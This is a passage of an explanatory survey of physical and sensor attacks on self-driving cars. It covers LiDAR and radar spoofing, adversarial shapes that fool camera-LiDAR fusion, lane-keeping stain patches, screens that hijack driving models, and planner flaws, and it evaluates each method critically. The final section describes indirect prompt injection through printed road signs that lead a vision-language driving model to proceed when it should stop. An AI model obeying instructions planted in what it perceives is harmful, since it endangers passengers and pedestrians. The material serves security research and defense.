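*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that electromagnetic interference can also reach the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition, and the parts that steer its beam. These parts were vulnerable even though LiDARs undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. Checking the pulses' fingerprints would not necessarily prevent the resulting errors, because the interference can distort the measurement of a genuine echo.

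### False positions

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to find its own position by matching each scan against a map or earlier scans. False points don't have to resemble an object to make the scans line up in the wrong place. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how vulnerable this matching is, used it to guide an attack, and demonstrated the attack on a robot traveling a long distance.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) injects changing patterns of points and depends less on the shape of the surroundings. However, the attacker must know the LiDAR's scan pattern, so timing randomization or pulse signatures may limit the attack. The paper's software defense, ISD-SLAM, suppressed sudden position errors, but its best settings are hard to find for an unknown route.

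### LiDAR defenses and their costs

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues rated the protection that three existing LiDAR features offer. They recommend timing randomization most strongly because it costs so little.

| Feature | Protection against false objects | Protection against removal | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing randomization | High | High | Slight delay |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Medium | High | Eye-safety risk, some delay, much shorter range |
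| Firing several lasers at once | Low | None | Slight delay, slightly shorter range |

The "high" rating for timing randomization against removal seems generous. Randomization lowered the success rate against detectors by 35% on average, but the simulated car with randomized timing still hit the sedan in every run when the attack began early enough. Randomization also does not prevent a relay attack, in which the attacker reacts to each pulse instead of predicting it. The false points in a relay attack will, however, be no closer than the attacker.

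A stronger fingerprint needs a longer code, which requires more pulses per measurement, but the total laser power must stay low enough to protect people's eyes. If the LiDAR divides that power equally among $N$ pulses, each has $1/N$ of it, and the sensor's range falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the original. Using four pulses instead of one would cut a 200-meter range to about 100 meters. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues suggest finding more efficient codes or using a wavelength that is safer for the eye, such as 1,550 nanometers.

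The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* chooses new random parameters for every shot. Its designers assume that the attacker may know how the defense works but cannot predict these parameters. The LiDAR should then measure distance using only echoes of its own laser. This is a stricter standard than preventing accidental interference between sensors, which is what manufacturers designed earlier fingerprints to do.

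Another approach is to recover the missing points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) challenges the belief that software cannot undo a jamming attack. It uses a neural network to reconstruct the point cloud from the full waveform, a record of how the strength of the received light changes over time. A LiDAR usually reduces this record to one or a few distances per shot, but the full waveform may still contain the real echo among the false pulses.

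Even if the software cannot recover the scene, it may be able to recognize the attack. High-frequency removal scatters points in a random pattern that rarely occurs otherwise. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend checking for this pattern and switching to a safer driving mode, for instance by slowing down. But slowing down would not stop an attacker who wants to block traffic. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also addresses detection.

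### How radar measures distance and speed

Many car radars send a continuous radio wave whose frequency rises steadily before starting again. Each sweep is called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference depends on how long the echo took. As Khan and colleagues explain, the radar multiplies the outgoing and returning signals to produce a "beat" signal. If the frequency rises by $S$ hertz per second, a stationary object at distance $d$ produces a beat frequency of

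$$f_b=\frac{2Sd}{c}$$

Suppose the radar's frequency rises by 15 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from 30 meters away returns after 200 nanoseconds, so the beat frequency is 3 megahertz. An attacker's matching chirp that arrives 100 nanoseconds after this echo produces a beat frequency of 4.5 megahertz, and the radar reports an object at 45 meters.

The radar finds an object's speed by comparing successive chirps. As the object moves, the phase of the beat signal, its position in the wave's cycle, changes by

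$$\Delta\phi=\frac{4\pi vT}{\lambda}$$

where $v$ is the object's speed toward or away from the radar, $T$ is the time between chirps and $\lambda$ is the wavelength, about 4 millimeters for many car radars. At 10 meters per second and with 50 microseconds between chirps, the object moves half a millimeter and the phase changes by 90 degrees. A convincing false car must have a speed that agrees with its changing distance, so the attacker has to control both the delay and the phase.

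### Radar spoofing

Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single attacking radar to control both the distance and the speed that the target radar measured. The target radar registered a vehicle making an emergency stop in one test and a vehicle accelerating in another, and the measured distance and speed were consistent with each other in both tests.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) appears to describe the same experiment, in which 15-meter cables connected two radios. Using a cable avoids having to aim a signal through the air at a moving car. The paper claims the first spoofing attack on a radar in a "real-world, unrestricted environment", but Yan and colleagues had already spoofed a Tesla's radar in 2016, so the claim depends on what counts as unrestricted.

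Other attacks can change how real objects appear to the sensor as well as add false ones. *Who Is in Control?* (2021) describes changing an object's apparent position, and *MadRadar* (2024) describes adding false objects, hiding real ones and changing their apparent positions.

Timing is a major obstacle for an attacker who has to predict the chirps. If the attacker's clock runs one part per million faster or slower than the radar's, the two drift apart by a microsecond every second, which would move the false object 150 meters in that second if left uncorrected. In *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, Graff and Humphreys (2023) write that the attacker must also estimate the frequency sweep precisely and correct for the motion of both vehicles. They developed a method for doing this with ordinary radar equipment but tested it only in simulation.

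Radar designers also try to make the signal unpredictable. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* reviews designs that vary the chirps at random or hop between frequencies, which can also reduce accidental interference. In a challenge-response system, the radar rejects any reflection it cannot match to a beam it sent. These measures might not stop an attacker who receives the real chirp and sends it back after a delay, since the copy contains the same random changes. As with LiDAR, the false object would be no closer than the attacker. A strong enough jamming signal could still drown out the real echoes, even if the radar identified it as false.

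## Shaped objects and attacks on several sensors at once

Most of the attacks described so far interfere with only one sensor. A sticker on a sign leaves the LiDAR's points unchanged, and a false laser echo adds nothing to the camera image, so a car with both sensors could defend itself by checking one against the other. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, call this a widely accepted defense that nobody had tested. It assumes that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once.

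When a single object fools both the camera and the LiDAR, their errors are not independent, so both sensors can fail together more often than they would under independent errors. If one attack fooled the camera in 10% of frames and another independently fooled the LiDAR in 10%, both would fail together in only 1% of frames.

When a car's two sensors disagree, the car also has no direct way to tell which one is under attack. It needs a rule for resolving the conflict, and that rule determines what an attacker has to do.

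| Rule for reporting an obstacle | To hide a real obstacle | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's detection is enough | Fool both sensors | Fool one sensor |
| Both sensors must detect it | Fool one sensor | Fool both sensors |

Neither rule protects the car against both kinds of attack. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the attacker can then try to fool two of the three.

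### Where early and late fusion can fail

Late fusion has to match the camera's list of objects with the LiDAR's, and Khan and colleagues describe a common test for this. The system projects the LiDAR's 3D box $b_L$ into the camera image and measures how much it overlaps the camera's box $b_C$:

$$\frac{\text{area}\big(\text{Proj}(b_L)\cap b_C\big)}{\text{area}\big(\text{Proj}(b_L)\cup b_C\big)}>\tau$$

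The boxes match if this ratio exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Late fusion lets developers inspect each list separately and add fixed safety rules, and Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware used it for this reason. But an attacker can target each detector separately. The comparison also takes place in a flat image, so it does not check whether the camera and the LiDAR give the same distance.

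In early fusion, a single network searches the combined data for objects. This preserves more detail but requires precise alignment between the sensors. Training determines how much weight the network gives each sensor, and the network need not check whether the sensors agree. A strong error in one sensor's data may therefore outweigh correct data from the other. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024), included in Khan and colleagues' survey, presents an attack on fusion detectors through the camera alone.

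### Objects that LiDAR detectors miss

A LiDAR detector recognizes an object from the arrangement of its points, so an attacker can change the detector's output by changing the object's shape. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, a method that optimizes a digital object's surface until a detector misses the object. The researchers 3D-printed one such object, drove past it with a LiDAR and ran Apollo's LiDAR software on the recorded points. The software missed the object in all 36 frames. It also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames, but that miss rate is unlikely to explain 36 misses in a row.

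In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu and colleagues hid a car by placing a much smaller object on its roof. They adjusted the object's shape to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there. Because cars sometimes carry furniture or sports equipment on the roof, the researchers considered such an error plausible even without an attacker. According to *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023), the object hid vehicles about 80% of the time and did not have to match a particular vehicle. Khan and colleagues found no real-world test of this attack.

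### One shape for two sensors

Neither of these objects was meant to fool a camera. Cao, Wang and colleagues looked for a shape that would hide an object from both the camera and the LiDAR. A dent or a tilted surface changes both where the LiDAR's pulses land and the pixels in the camera image. Paint would change the image but barely alter the LiDAR's distance measurements.

Their method starts with a digital model of an ordinary object $S$, such as a traffic cone, and moves the corners of the small flat faces that make up its surface. In simplified form, it solves

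$$\min_{S^a}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L_a\big(t(S^a)\big)+\lambda L_r(S^a,S)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta(S^a,S)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $S^a$ is the altered object, and $t$ changes its position and rotation so that the attack works from many viewpoints. The loss $L_a$ adds the camera detector's confidence in the object to the LiDAR detector's. If neither detector reports the object, no late-fusion rule can recover it. The term $L_r$ favors a smooth, printable surface, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far any part of the surface can move.

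At each step, the program simulates how the laser pulses hit the object and what image the camera would record. It uses the sensors' actual positions on the car, so both simulations show the same object in the same place.

The main mathematical difficulty is that many LiDAR detectors, like Apollo's, work with features of grid cells rather than individual points. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing and gives the optimization no gradient to follow. Cao, Wang and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation. Along one axis, for a point at $u$ and a cell of length $L$ centered at $u_m$, it is

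$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\mu\big(|u-u_m|-L/2\big)\Big)$$

This value is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside it, and $\mu$ sets how sharply it changes at the edge. Multiplying the values for the three axes gives the point's membership in the cell. In the paper's example, linear interpolation gives a point a membership of 0.504 in the cell that contains it, while the smooth version gives almost exactly 1.

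The researchers first added the altered objects digitally to 100 recorded street scenes. They counted an attack as a success only if both detectors missed the object. The cone and a bench succeeded in every scene, and a child's toy car succeeded in 91% to 97%, depending on the detectors. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect came from the optimization. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original.

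The other tests used printed objects or a driving simulator.

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed cube, recorded from a real car | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature printed cone in a lab | Camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a simulated drive at 30 km/h | Simulated camera and LiDAR | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

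The lab test is the only one in which a physical object fooled both sensors. At full scale, the cone would be just 3 to 3.5 meters from the sensors, and a car would have to detect it much earlier to stop. The researchers tested distances of 5 to 35 meters only digitally, with success rates above 95%. They did not try the complete attack on a real car because of the cost and danger.

The attack was white-box. An object optimized for one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, but some of the pairs shared a detector. For example, when the researchers tried the miniature cone on a second pair, they changed only the LiDAR model. The result is therefore weak evidence about a car whose camera and LiDAR models are both unknown to the attacker. The researchers also did not test systems that fuse sensor data inside a neural network.

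The researchers tested several defenses. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate with the cone from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of ordinary cones. Retraining the camera detector on altered objects cut the success rate with the bench from 100% to 69%. The researchers did not redesign the objects to defeat either defense, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### False points that match a real car

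In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker could defeat fusion by interfering with the LiDAR alone. Their first attack was designed without regard to the camera and added up to 200 false LiDAR points to recorded street data. It generally succeeded in less than 5% of attempts against three of the four fusion detectors they tested. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. These results support fusion as a defense against attackers who consider only one sensor.

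The researchers then placed the false points where the camera already detected a real car. A single camera does not measure distance, so the detected car could be nearer or farther away. A car 1.8 meters wide at 25 meters fills the same width in the image as an object 2.3 meters wide at 32 meters. The box drawn around the car in the image therefore corresponds to a widening region of space called a frustum, shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off. The camera detection seems to support false LiDAR points placed anywhere in this region.

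In one example, the real car was 25 meters away and returned 238 LiDAR points. Adding only 20 points in a random pattern about 7 meters behind it made a fusion detector report the car at the false position instead of the real one. This frustum attack is black-box, so the attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the detection model.

The researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, four of which used fusion. They called a vehicle "attackable" if at least one combination of point count and distance worked. For every detector, nearly all vehicles 15 to 40 meters away were attackable with a false object. At 35 meters, the attack could hide about half the vehicles from every detector except EPNET. These figures are not success rates, because a real attacker would have to choose a combination without knowing whether it would work.

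Existing defenses were of little use. One of them, CARLO, rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, but it failed to stop at least 92% of the successful frustum attacks on each detector. An attacker could also make CARLO reject a real vehicle by adding points behind it, so that pulses seemed to pass through the vehicle. With 200 added points, this worked in more than 40% of attempts at 50 meters.

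The attack also worked over time. In a simulated intersection, the researchers moved a cluster of 65 false points toward the victim car over two seconds. The tracking software accepted 8 of the 10 positions and predicted a collision about a second later. They also ran Apollo on altered sensor recordings and replayed its commands in a simulator, where the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist.

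The physical evidence is much more limited. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points behind a real car, but both the LiDAR and the attacker's laser were stationary. They also used the VLP-16, the older LiDAR that proved unusually easy to spoof in later tests. Their random patterns varied by only about 10 centimeters in distance, whereas timing randomization in newer sensors scattered false points by 1.5 meters or more. Points scattered that widely would still lie in the frustum, but they might not look like a car.

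### A simulated phantom pedestrian

Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed attacking a car's camera and LiDAR together to create a false pedestrian. An infrared laser would add a human figure to the camera image while false LiDAR points appeared at the same place. The attacker would have to know roughly how the two sensors are aligned and time the signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimeters in 50 milliseconds, so a longer delay would noticeably separate the false figure from the false points.

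They tested this attack only in simulation, without firing a laser at any sensor. They pasted pictures of real pedestrians into recorded street images, added matching clusters of points to the LiDAR data, and ran a detector on the result. In their published example, the detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They gave no success rate across scenes.

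The simulation assumes that the attacker can already produce a convincing figure and place the LiDAR points perfectly. It leaves out the loss of laser power over distance, the camera's infrared filter and the overexposure that a strong laser can cause. Khan and colleagues also call their detector a fusion model, but they used PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as LiDAR-only. Unless Khan and colleagues modified it to use images, the false points alone could explain the detection, and the experiment would not show that fusion had failed.

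### Fusion as a defense

Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 papers in their survey proposed fusion as a defense, often without testing whether it would stop the attack. Only seven papers studied attacks on fusion, and two of those concerned how the car finds its own position rather than how it detects objects. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the close coordination needed to attack several sensors, and partly to companies keeping their fusion software private. The small number of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that fusion is secure.

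Cao, Wang and colleagues needed full knowledge of the detectors for their attack, and Hallyburton and colleagues note that other early attacks on fusion also required the model or a close copy of it. The frustum attack needs neither and tolerates imprecise placement of the false points, but the attacker must keep them inside the frustum while the victim's car moves. Hallyburton and colleagues did not demonstrate this physically. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sensor error is dangerous only if it persists through fusion and the later modules and changes how the car drives.

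Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest that adding radar would make an attack harder, but radar echoes also depend on an object's shape. Khan and colleagues cite *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack that used physical objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Even a car with all three sensors therefore needs testing against attacks designed to target them together.

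## Attacks on steering and driving decisions

A car does not always act on a misread sign or a false obstacle. Some attacks target its behavior more directly by changing the path it steers, the gap it keeps to the vehicle ahead, or its decision to go or stop.

### Fake lanes

Lane keeping, also called automated lane centering, is a driver-assistance feature that steers the car along the middle of its lane. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, the software plots a path midway between them, and a controller steers the car along that path. Because the network outputs lines rather than a label, an attacker tries to make it detect lines that are shifted, bent or not there at all.

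Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) showed that stickers on the road could make a Tesla's Autopilot misjudge the lane and steer into the one for oncoming traffic. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lab first found that Autopilot coped well with damaged lane markings, presumably because its training data included many broken or partly hidden lines. The lab then needed only three small stickers to mislead Autopilot, and the ability to recognize a lane from imperfect markings seems to have made this easier.

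Placing the stickers required no access to the car's computers, but the lab had such access during its research. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the work built on "root" privileges (full control of the Autopilot computer). The lab also used a compromised Autopilot to steer the car with a gamepad, which is hacking rather than a physical attack. In a reply quoted in The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla emphasized that the researchers had altered the car's physical surroundings.

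Members of the same lab later worked with university researchers on a fuller study, *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021). It reports extensive experiments on a Tesla Model S in which very unobtrusive marks made the lane detector find a lane that did not exist, misleading the car while it was steering itself. Like the 2019 stickers, these marks are an appearing attack that makes the system detect a false lane instead of a false object.

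### How steering errors build up

The 2019 stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, but drivers are supposed to use lane keeping on roads that have them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues therefore looked for an attack that works on marked roads. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models.

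An error in a single camera frame has almost no effect on lane keeping, because the system limits how fast the steering angle can change. In the cars that Sato and colleagues considered, the limit was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if one bad frame led the controller to request a 90-degree turn, the steering angle could change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, that would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters.

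Errors in the same direction add up quickly, however. Suppose the front wheels keep turning at a constant rate $r$, in radians per second. Their angle grows in proportion to time $t$, the car's heading changes in proportion to $t^2$, and its sideways distance from the original path is roughly

$$y\approx\frac{v^2\,r\,t^3}{6L}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $L$ is the distance between its axles. Take a car with axles 2.7 meters apart, whose steering wheel turns 16 degrees for every degree at the front wheels. At 72 km/h and the maximum steering rate, it would be 8 centimeters off its path after half a second and 67 centimeters off after a full second.

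The attack therefore has to work in many consecutive frames, and each frame depends on how the attack has already moved the car. If the attack pulls the car to the left in the first few frames, the next frame shows the road from farther left and at a different angle. If the pattern fails from that position, the system detects the real lane again and steers back. Expectation over transformation does not account for this dependence, because the attacker chooses the range of views in advance.

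Sato and colleagues simulated this feedback. They started from a video recorded on the target road and added a candidate pattern to the first frame. They then calculated how OpenPilot would steer, used a simple model of the car's motion to predict its next position, and shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match. Repeating this for every frame gave them the car's whole path under attack. In simplified form, an attack to the left solves

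$$\max_{P}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_{d}\rho_t'(d)-\lambda\,\Omega_t(P)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{MM}(s_t,\tau_t)$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, and $\rho_t'(d)$ is the slope of the desired path at point $d$ in frame $t$. The term $\Omega_t$ penalizes conspicuous patterns. In the constraint, the motion model $\mathrm{MM}$ computes the car's next state $s_{t+1}$ from its current state $s_t$ and the steering command $\tau_t$. The researchers used the slope of the path because the steering controller has no usable gradient. Bending the path also changes the steering, since the controller is designed to follow the path.

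### The dirty-road patch

The pattern looks like a patch of repaired road with pale stains. The researchers redrew the original lane lines over it and kept the stains darker than those lines, so a human driver would still see the correct lane.

They tested the attack in 80 scenarios, trying to steer the car once to the left and once to the right in each of 40 short recordings of real highway and local driving. An attack succeeded if the simulated car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of how long a driver takes to react to a hazard. This required a sideways shift of 73.5 centimeters on highways and 28.5 centimeters on local roads. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, depending on how faint the stains were, and the car left its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*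 (2020), the same team's preliminary study, had reported lane departures in as little as 1.3 seconds.

The patches in these tests were 5.4 meters wide and 24 to 36 meters long. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each of three methods succeeded when confined to areas of different lengths.

| Method | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch optimized with simulated steering | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
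| Patch optimized over many views of one frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Best fake white lane line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

The first two methods both aim to bend the path, so the gap between their results shows how much simulating the car's response matters. The third row suggests that short fake lines have little effect where real ones exist. The Tencent stickers covered less than 5 meters, but this comparison does not show how a Tesla would react to them on a marked road, because Sato and colleagues tested only OpenPilot.

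The researchers could not legally put a patch on a public road, so they tested the physical parts of the attack separately. In a 1:12 scale model with a printed road and patch, OpenPilot's camera device produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the predicted 23.4. Without the patch, the command was 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, it stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday. In a driving simulator, a car running OpenPilot hit a highway barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, though that patch was 70 meters long.

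To test whether other safety features would prevent a crash, the researchers drove a Toyota Camry at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes standing just outside its lane. They fed the false lane detections from the simulator directly into OpenPilot instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. Without the false detections, the car passed the boxes safely in all ten runs.

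The 2.5-second standard assumes that the driver reacts only once the car starts to drift. A driver could also take over on seeing the patch, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% chose to do so before the attack began to work, even when the patch had the most visible stains.

The attack was white-box, meaning it relied on access to the model's internals. Among three versions of OpenPilot's lane model, patches made for one version worked on another an average of 63% of the time, so success against a different company's system is uncertain. The researchers tried five defenses that alter the camera image, such as compressing it or adding noise. At settings that didn't harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

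### Following the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. If it estimates that distance with a camera, a wrong estimate can make the car speed up or brake at the wrong time. Guo and colleagues described an attack on adaptive cruise control in 2021.

An error in the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead does not always cause a crash. If the system aims for a gap of 30 meters and an attack makes the vehicle ahead seem a third farther away than it is, the car will close in until the apparent gap is 30 meters and the real gap is 22.5 meters. The smaller gap is stable but leaves less room for an emergency stop. To cause a collision in steady traffic, the attack has to make the error grow as the car gets closer or make the system stop detecting the vehicle ahead.

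### Driving models that respond to a screen

An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, so an attacker can optimize a pattern to change how the car drives. In 2019, Patel and colleagues did this in simulation with a roadside billboard that changed its picture based on the approaching car's position, to push the car onto a path the attacker had chosen. Because the picture changes, no single pattern has to work from every position, but the billboard stops affecting the car after it drives past.

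In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put the screen on the back of a car driving in front of the victim vehicle, where it stays in view. Their attack, JackZebra, aims to take the victim vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses while it appears to drive normally, so a passenger who does not know the city might not notice.

The attacker prepares five patterns in advance, each meant to produce a particular steering angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. For each one, the optimization solves

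$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\;L\big(f(x;\,\delta,\delta_b,\delta_s),\,y^*\big)$$

where $x$ is the original driving data, $\delta$ is the pattern, $y^*$ is the desired path, and $\delta_b$ and $\delta_s$ are limited changes to the background and to other inputs such as GPS. Rather than averaging over many conditions, this method searches for the ones in which the current pattern works worst, and then improves the pattern for them.

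During the attack, a rear-facing camera on the attacker's car measures how the victim is responding. The software calculates a steering correction

$$\Delta\phi=-k_l\,l_v-k_\theta\,\Delta\theta$$

from the victim's sideways distance $l_v$ to the attacker's route and the difference $\Delta\theta$ between its heading and the direction of that route. The constants $k_l$ and $k_\theta$ set how strongly it reacts to each. The screen then shows the pattern closest to the required correction. If the victim doesn't turn sharply enough, it gets a stronger pattern, so no single pattern has to work perfectly. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker's car stops and switches the screen off so that the victim will obey the signal too.

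The researchers tested two public driving models in the CARLA simulator, each on 39 false routes with one to three intersections. A hijacking counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 meters of the attacker's destination in time. Hijackings succeeded against both models on 34 of the 39 routes. They succeeded less often on longer routes, with 10 successes on the 13 routes with three intersections. The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after about three-quarters of the pattern switches.

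On one route tested in 14 combinations of weather and lighting, the attack failed to steer the car along the full route in three. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of them, and a reflection of the low sun changed its colors in the third. A defense that smooths high-contrast areas of the image reduced successful hijackings of one model from 13 of 14 routes to 9. On four of the other five, the car still followed 98% to 99% of the false route before drifting away from it.

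In most of these tests, the attacker had the victim model's parameters. The researchers also tried their patterns on two other versions of one model, on four routes. One version followed every false route to the end, and the other followed between 79% and 100% of each. These were related designs, so the result is weak evidence of how an unfamiliar commercial system would behave. The main results also include no control run with a blank screen on the car in front, so some of the effect may come from a tendency to follow that car.

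In the much more modest physical test, the researchers put a phone on the back of a small remote-controlled car and had a second car follow it indoors. A driving model on a separate computer steered the second car, which was supposed to go straight. The table gives the second car's average steering angle for each pattern shown on the phone.

| Indoor setting | No pattern | Left pattern | Straight pattern | Right pattern |
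|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4° right | 20.5° left | 5.3° left | 13.1° right |
| Second | 0.3° right | Not tested | 0.2° right | 10.0° right |

The patterns clearly influenced the steering in tests using a real camera and screen. But each run lasted less than 20 seconds and followed a fixed sequence of patterns, with no route or destination for the attacker to change. The abstract's claim that the attack brought victims to places the attacker had chosen in both simulated and real-world tests is therefore too strong. *Beyond Crash* suggests that cars could compare their movements with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over a longer period. A car that checks its planned route this way should notice a wrong turn, even if each steering command looks reasonable.

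Making an end-to-end model drive to a chosen place takes much more control than disrupting it. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, simulated blur from sound, stripes from electromagnetic interference, and a digital attack that adds false objects to the camera images. They tested two models, which also received data from sensors that were not under attack. The models' driving scores, which combine distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, still fell by as much as 99%. Even occasional disturbances caused serious failures, because each bad decision changes what the car encounters next. The tests used a single simulated route.

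### Harmless objects that stop the car

An attacker can also exploit the planner while perception works correctly. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who places ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or bicycles, beside the road. The car detects them accurately but still stops or gives up a maneuver, even though nothing is in its way.

Developers have good reason to make planners cautious, since one fatal crash can end a company's program. The planner in Apollo, for example, keeps a safety margin around each stationary object. In simplified form, it treats the lane as blocked if

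$$\min(R,\;o_R-b)-\max(L,\;o_L+b)<W$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the positions of the left and right lane edges, $o_L$ is the nearest edge of an object on the left, and $o_R$ is the nearest edge of one on the right. The margin $b$ is 0.4 meters, and the car's width $W$ is 2.11 meters.

If a lane is 2.7 meters wide and empty, with a box just outside each edge, the car would fit with almost 60 centimeters to spare. But the planner subtracts a 40-centimeter margin for each box, which leaves 1.9 meters, so it treats the lane as blocked. With only one box, 2.3 meters would remain and the car could continue. In a 3.6-meter lane, even two boxes would leave 2.8 meters, so the flaw matters mainly in narrow lanes.

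Wan and colleagues built a tool, PlanFuzz, to search for such flaws automatically. Defining excessive caution was hard, since a car should stop for a box directly in front of it. They wrote rules for situations in which a planner should not change its decision, such as when all the objects are outside the lane. The tool then generated scenes that obeyed these rules and traffic law, measured how close the planner came to making the wrong decision, and used that measurement to choose the next scenes.

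The tool found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. The researchers demonstrated three cases using simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles. In two, boxes or parked bicycles off the road made the car stop permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty intersection. In the third, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was staying in its lane.

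These planners follow programmed rules, so the attack falls outside a strict definition of an adversarial attack on machine learning. It is still relevant to cars that use machine learning for perception, because better perception or more sensors would only confirm that the boxes are there. Reducing the safety margin would stop some of the attacks, but the car would then pass closer to real obstacles.

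The study examined only open-source planners, so it is unknown whether commercial robotaxis have the same flaws. Wan and colleagues point to a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner, but Waymo had not published a cause. People have since stopped driverless taxis simply by putting a cone on the hood.

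### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The system might prompt the model for what is ahead and what the car should do, then carry out the answer. The model can read any text in view and may treat it as an instruction. Getting a model to follow instructions hidden in the material it is processing is called indirect prompt injection.

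In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) influenced driving decisions with signs printed in words that people can read. Simply telling the car to go was unreliable. In one example, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it drove on when the same word appeared in different colors.

The researchers therefore optimized both the wording and the colors. First, a language model suggested short commands, saw which ones worked, and suggested more. A search program then tried combinations of these commands and colors to solve

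$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^t\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the sign's wording and colors, $g$ adds the sign to street image $I_i$, $p$ is the question put to the model $f$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images in which the attack works. Using many images makes it more likely that the sign also works in images the attacker has not seen. The attack is black-box because it needs only the model's answers, though Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the question.

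The researchers pasted the signs digitally into street photographs and tested them on DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a series of questions about images from six cameras before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the attack produced the action the researchers wanted in 81.8% of trials on the images used to optimize the sign.

For a physical test, the researchers placed one small robotic car in front of another, so that the model controlling the rear car should stop it. They printed signs telling it to proceed and put them on or beside the front car. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer, with and without a sign. The researchers had not used the street images to optimize the signs.

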